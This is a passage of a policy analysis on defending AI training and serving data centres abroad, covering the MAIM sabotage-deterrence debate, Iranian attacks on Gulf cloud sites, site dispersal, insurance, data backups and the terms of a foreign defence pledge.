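Time also matters more at a site that trains frontier models than at a cloud zone. A cloud zone will be about as useful to its customers next year as it is today, so an attacker can threaten it for months and strike only if the threat fails. A training run ends after weeks or months, and the company can then copy the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, to another country. Wrecking the cluster after that doesn't remove the model. A rival that fears the model therefore has limited time to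 act and may think it will be worse off if it waits. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) argues that a lead of several months could bring a massive strategic advantage and lead to strikes on AI infrastructure.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether a data center is training AI models or serving them to users. In a Modern War Institute article, Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College expect a single training run to need up to 1 GW soon, and say that serving a finished model takes about half as much power as training. Stargate UAE at full size could be used for either purpose.

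### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) is the best-known account of how states might react to such sites. Dan Hendrycks directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

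Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence could overwhelm its rivals, perhaps even disarming their nuclear forces, and that everyone would be in danger if its developers lost control of the system. In their view, rivals could accept neither outcome, so they would sabotage the project before it succeeded. Frontier training is easy to sabotage because the sites are huge and give off too much heat to hide underground easily. Governments that understand this would hesitate to seek dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, MAIM relies on the threat of disabling a project before anyone has used the system.

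A protecting state's promise to respond to an armed attack covers the more severe actions a rival might take against such a facility much better than the less severe ones.

| Rung | Example | Would the promise apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Spies steal plans or model weights | No |
| Covert sabotage | An insider or hacker quietly spoils a training run | Probably not, because nothing visibly breaks |
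| Overt cyberattack | Hackers shut down the cooling or a nearby power plant | Arguable, depending on the damage |
| Physical attack | Missiles or drones hit the site | Yes, if the host declares an armed attack |
| Wider hostilities | The rival attacks targets unrelated to AI | Only if the promise covers the whole country |

Hendrycks and colleagues advise governments to state the steps of escalation clearly, so that nobody mistakes a limited step for the start of a war. They want companies to build large data centres in remote places, where an attack would harm fewer people. They also want companies to separate dangerous projects from ordinary AI services, so that a rival has no reason to attack a building that runs chatbots. They support inspections, and they advise against hardening sites so heavily that sabotage becomes impossible.

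The advice against hardening facilities conflicts directly with a protecting state's purpose, because a campus with good air defences, a cyber team and a promise of retaliation would be hard for a rival to disable.

### The case against MAIM and the replies

*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Jason Ross Arnold, AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that a government could easily miss a rival's real attempt to build superintelligence or attack a harmless project. For example, the United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for such an attempt, and sabotage it. Counting chips and buildings can mislead because better algorithms also drive progress. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model that took far less infrastructure than its American competitors' models.

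False alarms would be common even with good intelligence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 50 of 1,000 large clusters worldwide are part of an attempt to build superintelligence. Spies correctly flag 80 percent of those, or 40, and wrongly flag 10 percent of the other 950, or 95. Of the 135 alarms, about 70 percent would be false.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not governments adopt MAIM. They call the most dangerous step an intelligence recursion, in which a large fleet of AI systems does AI research without human help and each generation designs the next. They expect it to take months or years, which would give rivals time to notice and respond. Their essay appeared in AI Frontiers, which Hendrycks edits and which had published Arnold's critique.

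The recursion is also their main example of a red line, an act that would provoke sabotage. David Abecassis doubts that it can serve as one. *Refining MAIM*, his essay, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published as his personal view, argues that AI systems take over research gradually, so a developer can approach full automation without any single step that justifies an attack. If a recursion then took only days or weeks, rivals would see it too late. He also finds the argument for inspections circular, because a state would need to threaten sabotage to obtain them, but would need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

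Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a red line doesn't have to be exact. Courts enforce vague words such as "reasonable", and governments can explain their limits as events unfold. If talks fail, a small act of sabotage can show a rival that it has gone too far. Sabotage is a risky way to signal, since the rival has to interpret a hostile act as a limited warning.

Abecassis would draw the line earlier, at making advanced chips or concentrating them in data centres, because outsiders can observe these activities. This might be worse for a protecting state, because a 5 GW campus abroad could cross such a line just by existing, even if it only served customers.

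Critics also doubt that sabotage would achieve enough. Abecassis notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. Developers who discover tampering can restore an earlier copy of the model. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons.

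Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage doesn't have to stop a rival to be useful. It can steer the rival towards safer methods, make it spend money on protection and reveal how determined it is. This defence is plausible, but they are now making a much weaker claim, that sabotage can slow and shape a bid for dominance rather than deter it.

Doubts about whether an attack would cause much delay are weaker for a single site abroad. A company with no second cluster would have to stop its training run, and Amazon's Gulf regions were still not back to normal after half a year. One foreign campus is also a far easier military target than a whole national industry.

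### What a pledge would change

Fear of sabotage is also the starting point of the case for a pledge. Baum and colleagues suggested in 2022 that credible threats to retaliate for attacks on essential AI infrastructure could let rival AI powers coexist fairly peacefully, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025). In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy in which the United States promises massive retaliation, hardens its sites and hides its progress. They call it risky, but not obviously riskier than mutual sabotage without clear rules.

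Game theory shows when such a threat could work. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the race between two countries to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across most tasks, as a prisoner's dilemma. Both countries grow fastest if they cooperate, but whatever one does, the other does better by sabotaging it. The table gives invented payoffs for one country.

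| | Rival refrains | Rival sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| Refrain | 3 | 0 |
| Sabotage | 4 | 1 |

Sabotage gains the state 1 point in either column, so a pledge to impose a 5-point punishment could deter it even if the punishment were far from certain. But suppose the state's leaders believe that the rival's project would end their country's independence, so that sabotage is worth 100 points to them. Even a certain 5-point punishment wouldn't stop them. A conventional pledge is therefore most likely to deter sabotage when the state has little to gain from it.

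Nobody has tested a pledge to defend an AI project. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to severe cyberattacks on infrastructure, and that no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid. Wildeford and Delaney cite a similar threat in the 2018 US nuclear posture review as a reason China might not dare to sabotage an American project. The grid's survival is weak evidence that such threats deter attacks, because rivals may have had no wish to attack it. A threat made to protect the American mainland also may not be believable for a campus in Asia or the Gulf.

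Past decisions about whether to attack nuclear programmes provide a little more evidence. Israel bombed nuclear sites in Iraq and Syria, and the United States has bombed Iran's, but none of these countries had nuclear weapons. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, and the Soviet Union considered it in 1969, after China had tested a bomb, but neither did so. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to the American campaign against Iran's programme, but that campaign is a poor guide to how China and the United States would treat each other.

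#### Whether protection looks like preparation

Hendrycks and Khoja think that a state which hardens its project and refuses transparency would confirm its hostile intentions. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, instead want the United States to make its AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack, because a rival would then gain less by striking first. Mazarr agrees with them, arguing that nuclear peace rested on each side's ability to retaliate after an attack, whereas MAIM would keep both sides ready to attack first.

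There is no direct evidence on who is right. The closest comes from an exercise that RAND, an American research institute, ran six times, in which participants learned that China had started a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within a year and then advised an imaginary president. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response. This supports the idea that fear of falling behind makes people take risks, but the exercise didn't test whether defences around a site add to that fear.

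How a facility is protected probably affects how threatening it looks to a rival. Spare transformers and backup copies reduce the damage from an attack without hiding anything, but an underground hall guarded by foreign troops could look like a secret project. Emirati planners are considering underground construction because of Iranian weapons, and Chinese analysts might wrongly conclude that its purpose is secrecy.

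#### From a secret act to an open clash

If hackers secretly sabotage a training run, the victim can repair the damage without disclosing the attack. A public pledge to defend the facility makes that harder. Once the host declares an attack and asks for help, the protecting state has to act against a nuclear power or be seen to back down. Wildeford and Delaney worry that even a cyberattack on an American project could end in nuclear war.

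The evidence on whether covert sabotage would stay limited is mixed and comes from games. In two tabletop exercises, Abecassis has seen players representing the United States and China sabotage each other's projects. Both sides continued more slowly, and he has not yet seen even physical strikes halt AI development, though he warns that the sample is small. In Intelligence Rising, a board game about the AI race, governments that fall behind sometimes turn to military action, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025).

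A protecting state can reduce this risk by leaving covert sabotage out of its pledge. It can respond to sabotage with cyber help and a private warning, and promise a military response only if an attack causes physical destruction. A rival may read that as permission to sabotage covertly, but it would probably try that anyway, and a spoiled training run does far less harm than a war.

### Southern Taiwan and Johor

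China is the power most likely to see American training sites as a threat, though it may not see them that way yet. Mazarr finds that most reports describe Chinese experts as expecting gradual competition and seeing no strategic defeat approaching. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* predicts that China will follow American projects closely but notes that many influential people there doubt that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence.

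Companies are building data centres and cable links in southern Taiwan. Most analysts expect that a Chinese invasion would aim for major ports or the area around Taipei, in the north. Vogt and Kollars suggest that AI hubs in the south could give China another point of leverage, because its forces might seize them and keep them working.

An attacker who wants to use a data centre has reason not to destroy it, so forces that can stop a landing would matter more than a Patriot battery at the site. A small guard could not prevent a quick seizure. The operator could make the site less valuable to capture by preparing to erase the models and disable the chips. If China knew of that plan, it would have less reason to seize the site but also less reason to spare it.

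American policy on Taiwan stops short of a promise to fight. As Abecassis describes it, the implied red line is a large-scale attack, which everyone would see, but it is uncertain whether American forces would fight. A written pledge against sabotage, by contrast, would promise a definite response to an act that may go undetected or that the attacker can deny.

A US pledge to defend a named data centre in Taiwan would be a firmer commitment than Washington has made to Taiwan itself. Beijing would probably treat any written promise as the end of Washington's existing policy on Taiwan. The pledge would also raise a legal problem, because collective self-defence normally requires the victim state to declare that it has been attacked, and most governments, including the American one, don't formally recognise Taiwan as a state. An AI race would itself make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn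 into a war, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026). Backup copies abroad and help with cyber defence would protect much of what matters without adding to that danger.

Singapore is a hub for undersea cables but has little room left for data centres, so American, Chinese and other companies have built them across the border in Johor, in southern Malaysia. Vogt and Kollars find it hard to imagine China attacking Malaysia directly. But they think that in a wider war Beijing might use diplomatic pressure to deny American companies access to their sites, or try to cut data flows from Johor to Singapore, which gives logistical support to the US military.

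A promise to respond to armed attack would not apply in that case. Malaysia already belongs to the Five Power Defence Arrangements, under which Britain, Australia and New Zealand consult with Malaysia and Singapore if either faces an armed attack or the threat of one. The United States is not a member. An American pledge to defend the data centres could make Malaysia look like a party to the rivalry, which it has long tried to avoid. Guaranteed access in contracts, additional cable routes and spare capacity elsewhere would deal better with the pressure that Vogt and Kollars describe. Beijing may also hold back because Chinese companies in Johor probably depend on some of the same power and cables.

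### Showing a rival what the site does

If a rival might attack a project out of fear, the protecting state can try to reduce that fear. In the false-alarm example, if inspections cut the share of harmless clusters that spies wrongly flag from 10 percent to 1 percent, false alarms would fall from 95 to about 10, compared with 40 correct ones. Hendrycks and Khoja mention two tools for this, chips that can prove their location and AI systems that help inspect data centres.

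Researchers writing in 2026 have moved towards such measures but disagree about what should back them up. Root's model becomes more unstable when he adds powerful new weapons, repeated rounds and the option of striking first. Cooperation becomes possible once he includes dangers that both countries share, such as misuse or loss of control. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) proposes that the United States show it would not use powerful AI to destroy other countries' independence, because an adversary that expected to lose its independence might risk nuclear war to prevent it. Mazarr suggests formal American and Chinese commitments not to attack each other's AI progress, but admits that there is too little trust for promises alone to solve the problem.

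The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank that favours strong nuclear forces, doubts that rules agreed with China would ease the rivalry. It argues that Beijing has a record of taking the benefits of trade agreements while avoiding their obligations. It also rejects the comparison with arms control, because AI is a general-purpose technology that can't be counted and capped like missiles. That objection is strong against a treaty covering a whole country's AI, but weaker against an inspection of one campus, where inspectors can count the chips and read the electricity meters.

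Inspectors who do only that would still not know what the chips were computing. With better access, they may learn how to copy a training run or where to sabotage it. Arnold notes that spying on a rival's progress is hard to tell apart from stealing its secrets. One option is to use inspectors from a third country, who could report only whether the site was training a model above an agreed size.

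The simplest course may be for the operator to use a foreign campus to serve customers and to train elsewhere the models that rivals fear most. The protecting state could make this a condition of its pledge, and the auditor who confirms that no military work takes place there could check it too. The host would lose some prestige, and a rival might not believe the auditor. If the operator insists on frontier training at the campus, it can use a separate building with its own power supply, so that a rival who decides to stop the training has less reason to shut down the computing that the country's banks rely on.

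## Weighing a commitment against protection without one

A host state and an operator can do a good deal to protect a data centre without a foreign security commitment. They can reinforce or bury the buildings, spread the site out, stock spare parts, keep copies of data abroad, buy insurance, and put their most sensitive work somewhere safer. None of these steps puts a foreign soldier in danger or obliges anyone to retaliate. A protecting state needs to know how much protection they provide before it decides what to add.

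### The redesign of the Abu Dhabi campus

The UAE originally planned its 5 GW campus as a single site of 26 square kilometres. Officials began reviewing that plan soon after Iran started firing at the Gulf, according to six people cited in a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Four of the six expected the campus to become a network of data centres across the country. The first gigawatt is likely to go ahead near Al Dhafra Air Base, with some changes to protect it against air attack.

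Officials are also considering putting the facilities that hold the most sensitive data, such as military data, inside mountains. But the UAE's mountains are in the north and northeast, and Ras Al Khaimah, one of the likely sites, is much closer to Iran than Abu Dhabi is. Rock would protect the servers better, but air-defence crews would have less time to react. Warner (2026), in *UAE infrastructure moves underground*, reports that parts of Dubai's new airport may also go below ground.

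G42 told Reuters that work was "progressing as planned" and that the project's details were under continuous review for security and resilience. This doesn't contradict the anonymous sources, since G42 can keep building the first phase while the government redraws the rest. Reuters could not find out how close officials were to a new master plan, or how the changes would affect costs and timing. The report is good evidence of what Emirati planners think is prudent, but they haven't yet committed to it.

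### One site or five

If 1 GW of chips on one campus draws its power through one substation, a single hit on that substation stops the whole gigawatt. Splitting the same chips among five 200 MW sites, each with its own substation, limits the loss from a single hit to 200 MW. But a Patriot battery can defend against ballistic missiles only within a few tens of kilometres, so five widely spaced sites could need up to five batteries. Keeping five deployed would occupy about 15 of the US Army's 60 or so batteries, allowing for crews who are training or recovering.

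The table below applies the earlier illustrative attack to four layouts. The attacker fires 20 ballistic missiles, and each interceptor has an 80 percent chance of destroying its target. Any missile that gets through shuts down the whole site it hits. The attacker knows the layout and divides the missiles to do the most harm.

| Layout of 1 GW | Batteries | Interceptors | Average capacity lost |
|---|---|---|---|
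| One campus, one substation | 1 | 40 | 560 MW |
| Five sites within one battery's range, five substations | 1 | 40 | 150 MW |
| Five distant sites that split the same stock | 5 | 40 | 420 MW |
| Five distant sites, each with a full stock | 5 | 200 | 110 MW |

Placing five separate substations within one battery's range cuts the average loss by almost three-quarters with no extra interceptors. Moving the sites far apart loses most of that gain if they have to split the same stock. Each site then has eight interceptors, and the attacker does best by firing six or seven missiles at each of three sites. Distant sites do better than the compact layout only if the defender has 160 more PAC-3s, which cost about $640 million and equal more than three months of the factory's output.

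Distance has other advantages that the table leaves out. A single battery depends on one radar, so destroying that radar exposes all five nearby sites at once. Distant sites can also be further from Al Dhafra, which Iran has attacked. The layout matters less against drones. Guns and interceptor drones reach only a few kilometres, so every site needs its own either way.

Splitting a campus also makes it less useful for training. According to Clubic's *Guerre en Iran : la menace des bombardements bouleverse la stratégie de déploiement*, longer links between the chips slow training, so the same budget buys less computing. The article adds that a dispersed project takes longer to build and costs more.

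### Concrete, rock and spare transformers

Delay is a bigger drawback of putting a data centre underground than the added construction cost. Jones (2026), *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war*, reports estimates from Larry Hall, who sells space in converted bunkers. He put underground construction in the United States at more than $2,000 per square foot, about twice the price above ground, and thought it would take over three years, compared with one and a half to three for an ordinary data centre. A bunker the size of a city block might cost $200 million before power, cooling and servers, about $100 million more than the same hall on the surface. Hall has an interest in making bunkers sound practical, and he said building in the Middle East can cost more.

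Delay can easily cost more than that. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), estimates that each year's delay costs a 100 MW American data centre about $550 million over its life. The estimate comes from a financial model that, the paper cautions, relies on public data and contestable assumptions. On that estimate, if building underground adds a year, the delay costs about as much as the extra concrete for five of Hall's bunkers.

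A buried hall also needs equipment on the surface, including chillers to release its heat and a substation to supply its power. Brookings doubts that reinforced construction, underground halls, jamming and air defences together would reliably withstand sustained swarms of cheap drones or the loss of outside power. An operator with a limited budget should therefore protect the substation and chillers before burying the chips. Ukraine has built concrete shelters around some of its grid transformers. These shelters help against drones and debris but give little protection against a direct hit from a ballistic missile.

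Spare transformers are cheap by comparison, but operators need to order them early. Siemens Energy board member Tim Oliver Holt told Reuters that delivery can take up to four years, according to Freedom Bunker's *Siemens Energy Lands $1.5B Saudi Power Grid Deal As Regional War Persists* (2026). The German manufacturer will supply Saudi Arabia with transformers and other grid equipment over seven years and is expanding its factory in Dammam, which may shorten the wait for Saudi buyers.

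Humain's grid loan gives a rough idea of the price. It comes to about $74 million for 200 MW, including transmission lines and substations. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a new 100 MW data centre earns nearly $200 million a month at full capacity. On those figures, a 200 MW site would earn enough in less than six days to pay for a complete duplicate set of grid equipment. The operator should store the spares away from the site so that one attack can't destroy both sets. The host could also keep a shared pool of spares for several operators if they agreed on common designs.

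### Copies of data abroad

Murat Kantarcioglu, a computer scientist at Virginia Tech, told Jones that the cheapest way to protect data is to store copies in different regions. Many customers keep their copies in the same region because moving data within it costs less. He recommends paying more to store them farther apart, which might have helped the customers who lost data in Amazon's Gulf regions.

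Gulf governments also faced a legal obstacle to moving their data abroad. In the early 2020s they passed data-localisation laws, which require sensitive public-sector data to stay inside the country, partly to reduce dependence on foreign infrastructure. When cloud companies advised customers in March to move their data elsewhere, these governments found that they could not legally do so, according to Responsible Statecraft, which kept the data within range of Iranian drones.

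Ukraine had a similar restriction until its parliament changed the law about a week before Russia invaded in 2022. Cloud companies then helped copy government records to data centres elsewhere in Europe, and an early Russian missile strike hit a government data centre. A Gulf state might have less than a week's warning, but it can add an exception to its law now that lets ministries keep encrypted copies abroad in peacetime, so that nobody has to move them during an attack.

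Estonia's "data embassy" shows how a state can store copies of its data abroad without giving up control of them. Under a 2017 agreement, Estonia keeps copies of essential state databases on its own servers in a Luxembourg data centre, and Luxembourg gives the server room protections like those of an embassy. They wrote a special agreement because diplomatic law did not clearly cover such a room. A Gulf state could make the same arrangement with a country beyond Iran's reach. If an American company runs the building, American courts can order it to hand over data it controls, even abroad, so the Gulf state should hold the encryption keys itself. Saudi Arabia has proposed the reverse, a law that would let other governments store data in the kingdom under their own rules. That data would be within range of the Houthis.

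Copies reduce the harm from an attack more than the chance of one. They may take away some of the attacker's leverage, because a government whose payroll and banks still work is under less pressure to give in. But they don't protect the building, and the customer needs computers in the second country to run the systems on. Those may be hard to find if every customer in a region moves at once.

### What insurers will cover

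Insurance pays for damage but doesn't prevent it, and it has become scarce in the Gulf. In December 2026 the Greek newspaper Oikonomikos Tachydromos summarised a Financial Times report on two data centres in Dammam that a Saudi developer owns and Google uses. Their main lender, the French bank Natixis, required the developer to buy cover against political violence before it would refinance them. The premium is now several percent of the insured value, whereas such premiums were below 1 percent before the war. Tawuniya, a state-controlled Saudi insurer, took on the main policy and passed the risk to reinsurers in London.

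Natixis also asked Alphabet, Google's parent company, for a wider force majeure clause, which governs what happens to a contract when events beyond the parties' control disrupt it. Alphabet refused. A tenant with that much bargaining power can leave much of the war risk with the developer, its lender and its insurer.

Even buyers who accept the price can't get much war cover. Karan Chandan, a broker at WTW, said a project that could buy $250 million of war cover last year now struggles to get more than $50 million. Judging by the size of Humain's chip loan, $50 million would pay for about 2 percent of the chips at a 200 MW site. Giant data centres are hard to insure even in peaceful places. Hindustan Times' *Data centres are straining the insurance market* reports that the largest policies cover up to $8.5 billion for projects worth up to $25 billion. Stargate UAE costs about $30 billion.

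Insurers may also refuse to pay for a shutdown without physical damage, which traditional policies usually require. A broker at Howden called outages "a huge uninsured gap" in The Business Times' *US$7 trillion data-centre boom is creating gaps in insurance cover in Apac*. In March, firefighters in the UAE cut the power to Amazon machines that had not burned. Whether a policy covers such a shutdown depends on its wording, so an operator has reason to check what it says about power cuts ordered by the authorities.

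The premiums also indicate how much damage insurers expect. An insurer charging a 5 percent premium would break even if it expected a 20 percent chance each year of an attack that destroyed a quarter of the insured value. Premiums also include profit and a markup for scarce cover, so insurers probably expect smaller losses. A protecting state that doesn't want to promise force could sell such cover itself. The policy would be easier to believe than a military pledge because the buyer could enforce it in court, and the protecting state would risk only money.

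### Whether ties to Washington protect a host

The host can buy or build most of what it needs to protect AI infrastructure, but it can't quickly replace American ballistic missile interceptors, early-warning satellites or forces able to threaten Iran. Analysts disagree about whether depending on Washington for these makes a Gulf state safer.

Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*, argues that Iran wanted to frighten investors away and failed. The Gulf still has long-term state money and cheap energy, and it is close to customers in South Asia and East Africa. The UAE's ambassador in Washington said in May that his country was "doubling down" on American technology, and the investment firm Brookfield confirmed a $20 billion data-centre partnership in Qatar. In July, Soliman (2026), in *Iranian Attacks Need Not Change the Gulf's AI Ambitions*, also rejected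 the claim that nobody knows how to build AI infrastructure in contested territory.

Soliman wants the Gulf states and the United States to give data centres the same priority in air defence as energy facilities. Jesse Marks, quoted by Jones, argues that AI equipment is no more vulnerable to ballistic missiles than an oil refinery. According to Soliman's figures, 150 of 2,201 Iranian ballistic missiles and 253 of 5,208 drones had hit something by May 6. He concludes that defending AI data centres is "eminently feasible".

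His figures show that the defences worked well, but the 403 weapons that got through included the few that put two cloud regions out of service for half a year. The comparison with oil is also less reassuring than it sounds, because the IISS estimated up to $58 billion of damage to energy infrastructure in the same war. If data centres get the same priority as refineries, defending both would draw on the same interceptors, which Saudi Arabia was already moving around in October.

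Investors have also been less steady than Soliman suggests. Responsible Statecraft reports that Pure DC, a British developer, paused decisions on expanding in Abu Dhabi and elsewhere in the Middle East. The article blames the American alliance for the attacks, on the grounds that Iran left Chinese data centres in the Gulf alone and put G42 on its target list after the company sided with the United States.

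In CSIS's *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI*, Joseph Farsakh describes Gulf officials asking whether alignment made them safer or "paint[ed] a target" on them. He points out that Iran struck the UAE hardest, after it had committed itself most openly to the United States and Israel, and struck Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait less hard. He expects Gulf governments to seek more independence while keeping their technology partnerships.

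Both articles claim that the cloud serving Gulf banks was also processing targeting data for American forces. But Amazon's cloud is a worldwide network, and there is no public evidence that the buildings Iran hit did this work. Farsakh's comparison of countries is only suggestive, because the UAE also offered more targets. Keeping some distance from Washington didn't protect the other countries' economies either. Farsakh himself cites a Goldman Sachs projection that a long war could shrink the economies of Kuwait and Qatar by up to 14 percent, against about 5 percent for the UAE.

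An American company's name on a data centre probably makes an attack more likely, given Iran's lists, and American bases in the host country probably do too. There is much less evidence that a written promise to defend the data centre would add to the danger for a host that already has both. But a host with no American base could become a target by letting in an American battery to guard one campus.

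In July 2025, before the war, *Aligning global military posture with U.S. interests* (Kavanagh and Caldwell, 2025) made the opposite case from the protecting state's side. Writing for Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours a smaller American military role abroad, Kavanagh and Caldwell called the American presence in the Middle East too large for the interests at stake and recommended withdrawing fully from Kuwait and Qatar. They argued that forward forces can pull the United States into unnecessary wars and encourage partners to spend too little on their own defence.

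The war supports part of this argument, because Iran fired on the countries that host American forces. But those countries also relied on American radars and interceptors, and most could not have replaced them in time. Kavanagh and Caldwell would still use forces abroad to protect access to key waterways and natural resources. A data centre is neither, so under their approach it would be hard to justify an air-defence battery to protect one unless the United States came to depend on foreign computing as it once did on foreign oil.

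### Which work belongs within range

Brookings asks instead which kinds of AI work should be abroad at all, in which countries and on what conditions. It is beginning a nine-month project on this and has not yet proposed answers. But its distinction between training models and answering users' queries already narrows the problem, because answering queries works better near users, while a company can train a model almost anywhere with enough power.

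Soliman's own figures support the same division. A signal takes 25 to 40 milliseconds to travel from the Gulf to South Asia and back, compared with 150 to 200 from the American east coast. The shorter delay is a reason to answer Indian customers' questions from Abu Dhabi, but it makes no difference to a training run that lasts months. Answering customers' questions is thus the work with the best reason to be in the Gulf, and it is also the easiest to spread over several sites and move elsewhere in a crisis. A host and an operator can therefore protect it fairly well without a foreign commitment.

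Training is a harder case, because the Gulf's advantages for it are money, power and speed. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large data centre takes about 22 months to build in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain and 42 in Germany. Moving a project from the UAE to Texas would add little delay if power is available there. Moving it to Germany would add about 20 months, at a cost of roughly $900 million for a 100 MW site if delay costs as much there as in the United States.

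The war has already reduced the UAE's advantage. In the Carnegie paper's short-war scenario, returns in the UAE fall to 1.7 percent below American ones. In the long-war scenario, which assumes a year's delay and an annual war premium of 1 percent of capital spending, they fall to 7.8 percent below. Insurers are now charging several percent of the insured value, so a developer who bought full cover, if it were available, would earn even less.

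A state that agrees to defend an AI training campus in the Gulf is subsidising a location that may no longer be the cheapest. It may still have good reasons, such as keeping the host away from Chinese suppliers. But it should compare the promise with the cost of helping the company build at home, which would not require stationing an air-defence battery abroad.

### Terms to settle before signing

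#### Who pays

Forty PAC-3s cost about $160 million. By Carnegie's revenue estimate, a 1 GW campus would earn that in two and a half days, so the operator or the host can afford them. But the protecting state may wait years to replace the interceptors it uses. The host could repay it in kind by ordering replacements in advance and handing over its place in the production queue.

The host, not the operator, should make the payments. If a company pays for foreign soldiers, the soldiers look like hired guards, and the company may expect a say in how they are used. The operator can pay its share to the host through its lease or electricity price. South Korea's 2024 agreement with the United States is a model for payments between governments. Under the agreement, which runs to 2030, South Korea contributes a fixed sum towards the cost of American forces there, about 1.5 trillion won (roughly $1.1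 billion) for 2026.

#### What the operator does first

An operator that expects to be rescued has less reason to buy its own spares, so the commitment should take effect only after the operator meets certain conditions. These could include enough separate substations that losing any one stops no more than a fifth of the site, spare transformers stored elsewhere in the country, and blast protection for outdoor equipment. The operator would also have to help customers keep backups abroad and keep military work off the site.

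Inspectors can test most of this. They can disconnect one substation and time the recovery, or ask the operator to serve customers from another country for a day. John Bekisz, a security consultant, told Jones that he expects governments to introduce minimum standards and audits for data centres anyway. Meeting such standards is cheapest at the start, and the UAE's cyber security chief wants data centres protected "from the first design drawing", as Khaleej Times reported. The United States also has some leverage over operators because it can attach these conditions to export permission for the chips.

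#### When to review

Operators replace AI chips every three to six years, so a replacement is a natural time to review the commitment. By then the campus may be doing different work, or the host's crews may be able to defend it alone. The agreement should also require an early review if the operator starts frontier training, accepts military customers or sells the site.

A promise that expires on a published date gives an attacker a reason to wait until then. An agreement that renews automatically unless one side gives notice, and is reviewed in private, is safer.

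#### How to leave

Kavanagh and Caldwell note that the United States is often slow to bring forces home, and that temporary deployments gradually become normal. They want Washington to give partners clear timelines for withdrawal without waiting for them to build up their own defences. A timeline pushes the host to prepare, but if it is public, an attacker can use it to decide when to strike.

This has happened before in the Gulf. In January 1968 Britain announced that it would withdraw its forces from the region by the end of 1971. On November 30, 1971, just before British protection lapsed, Iranian forces landed on three islands claimed by two sheikhdoms that soon became part of the UAE. Iran had reached an agreement with Sharjah over one island but took the other two from Ras Al Khaimah by force. Iran had claimed the islands for years, but the British withdrawal removed the state that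 could have stopped the landing.

A protecting state can share its withdrawal timeline only with the host and hand over the defence in stages. The host's crews would first work beside the foreign crews, then run the battery with foreign advisers, and finally run it alone. The protecting state could keep sharing radar warnings and remain bound to consult, so that an attacker could not identify a single day when protection ended.

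The host may exaggerate threats to delay the foreign crews' departure, and an attacker could keep the crews in place by making new threats. The agreement can therefore limit the host to two requests for a postponement of, say, six months each.
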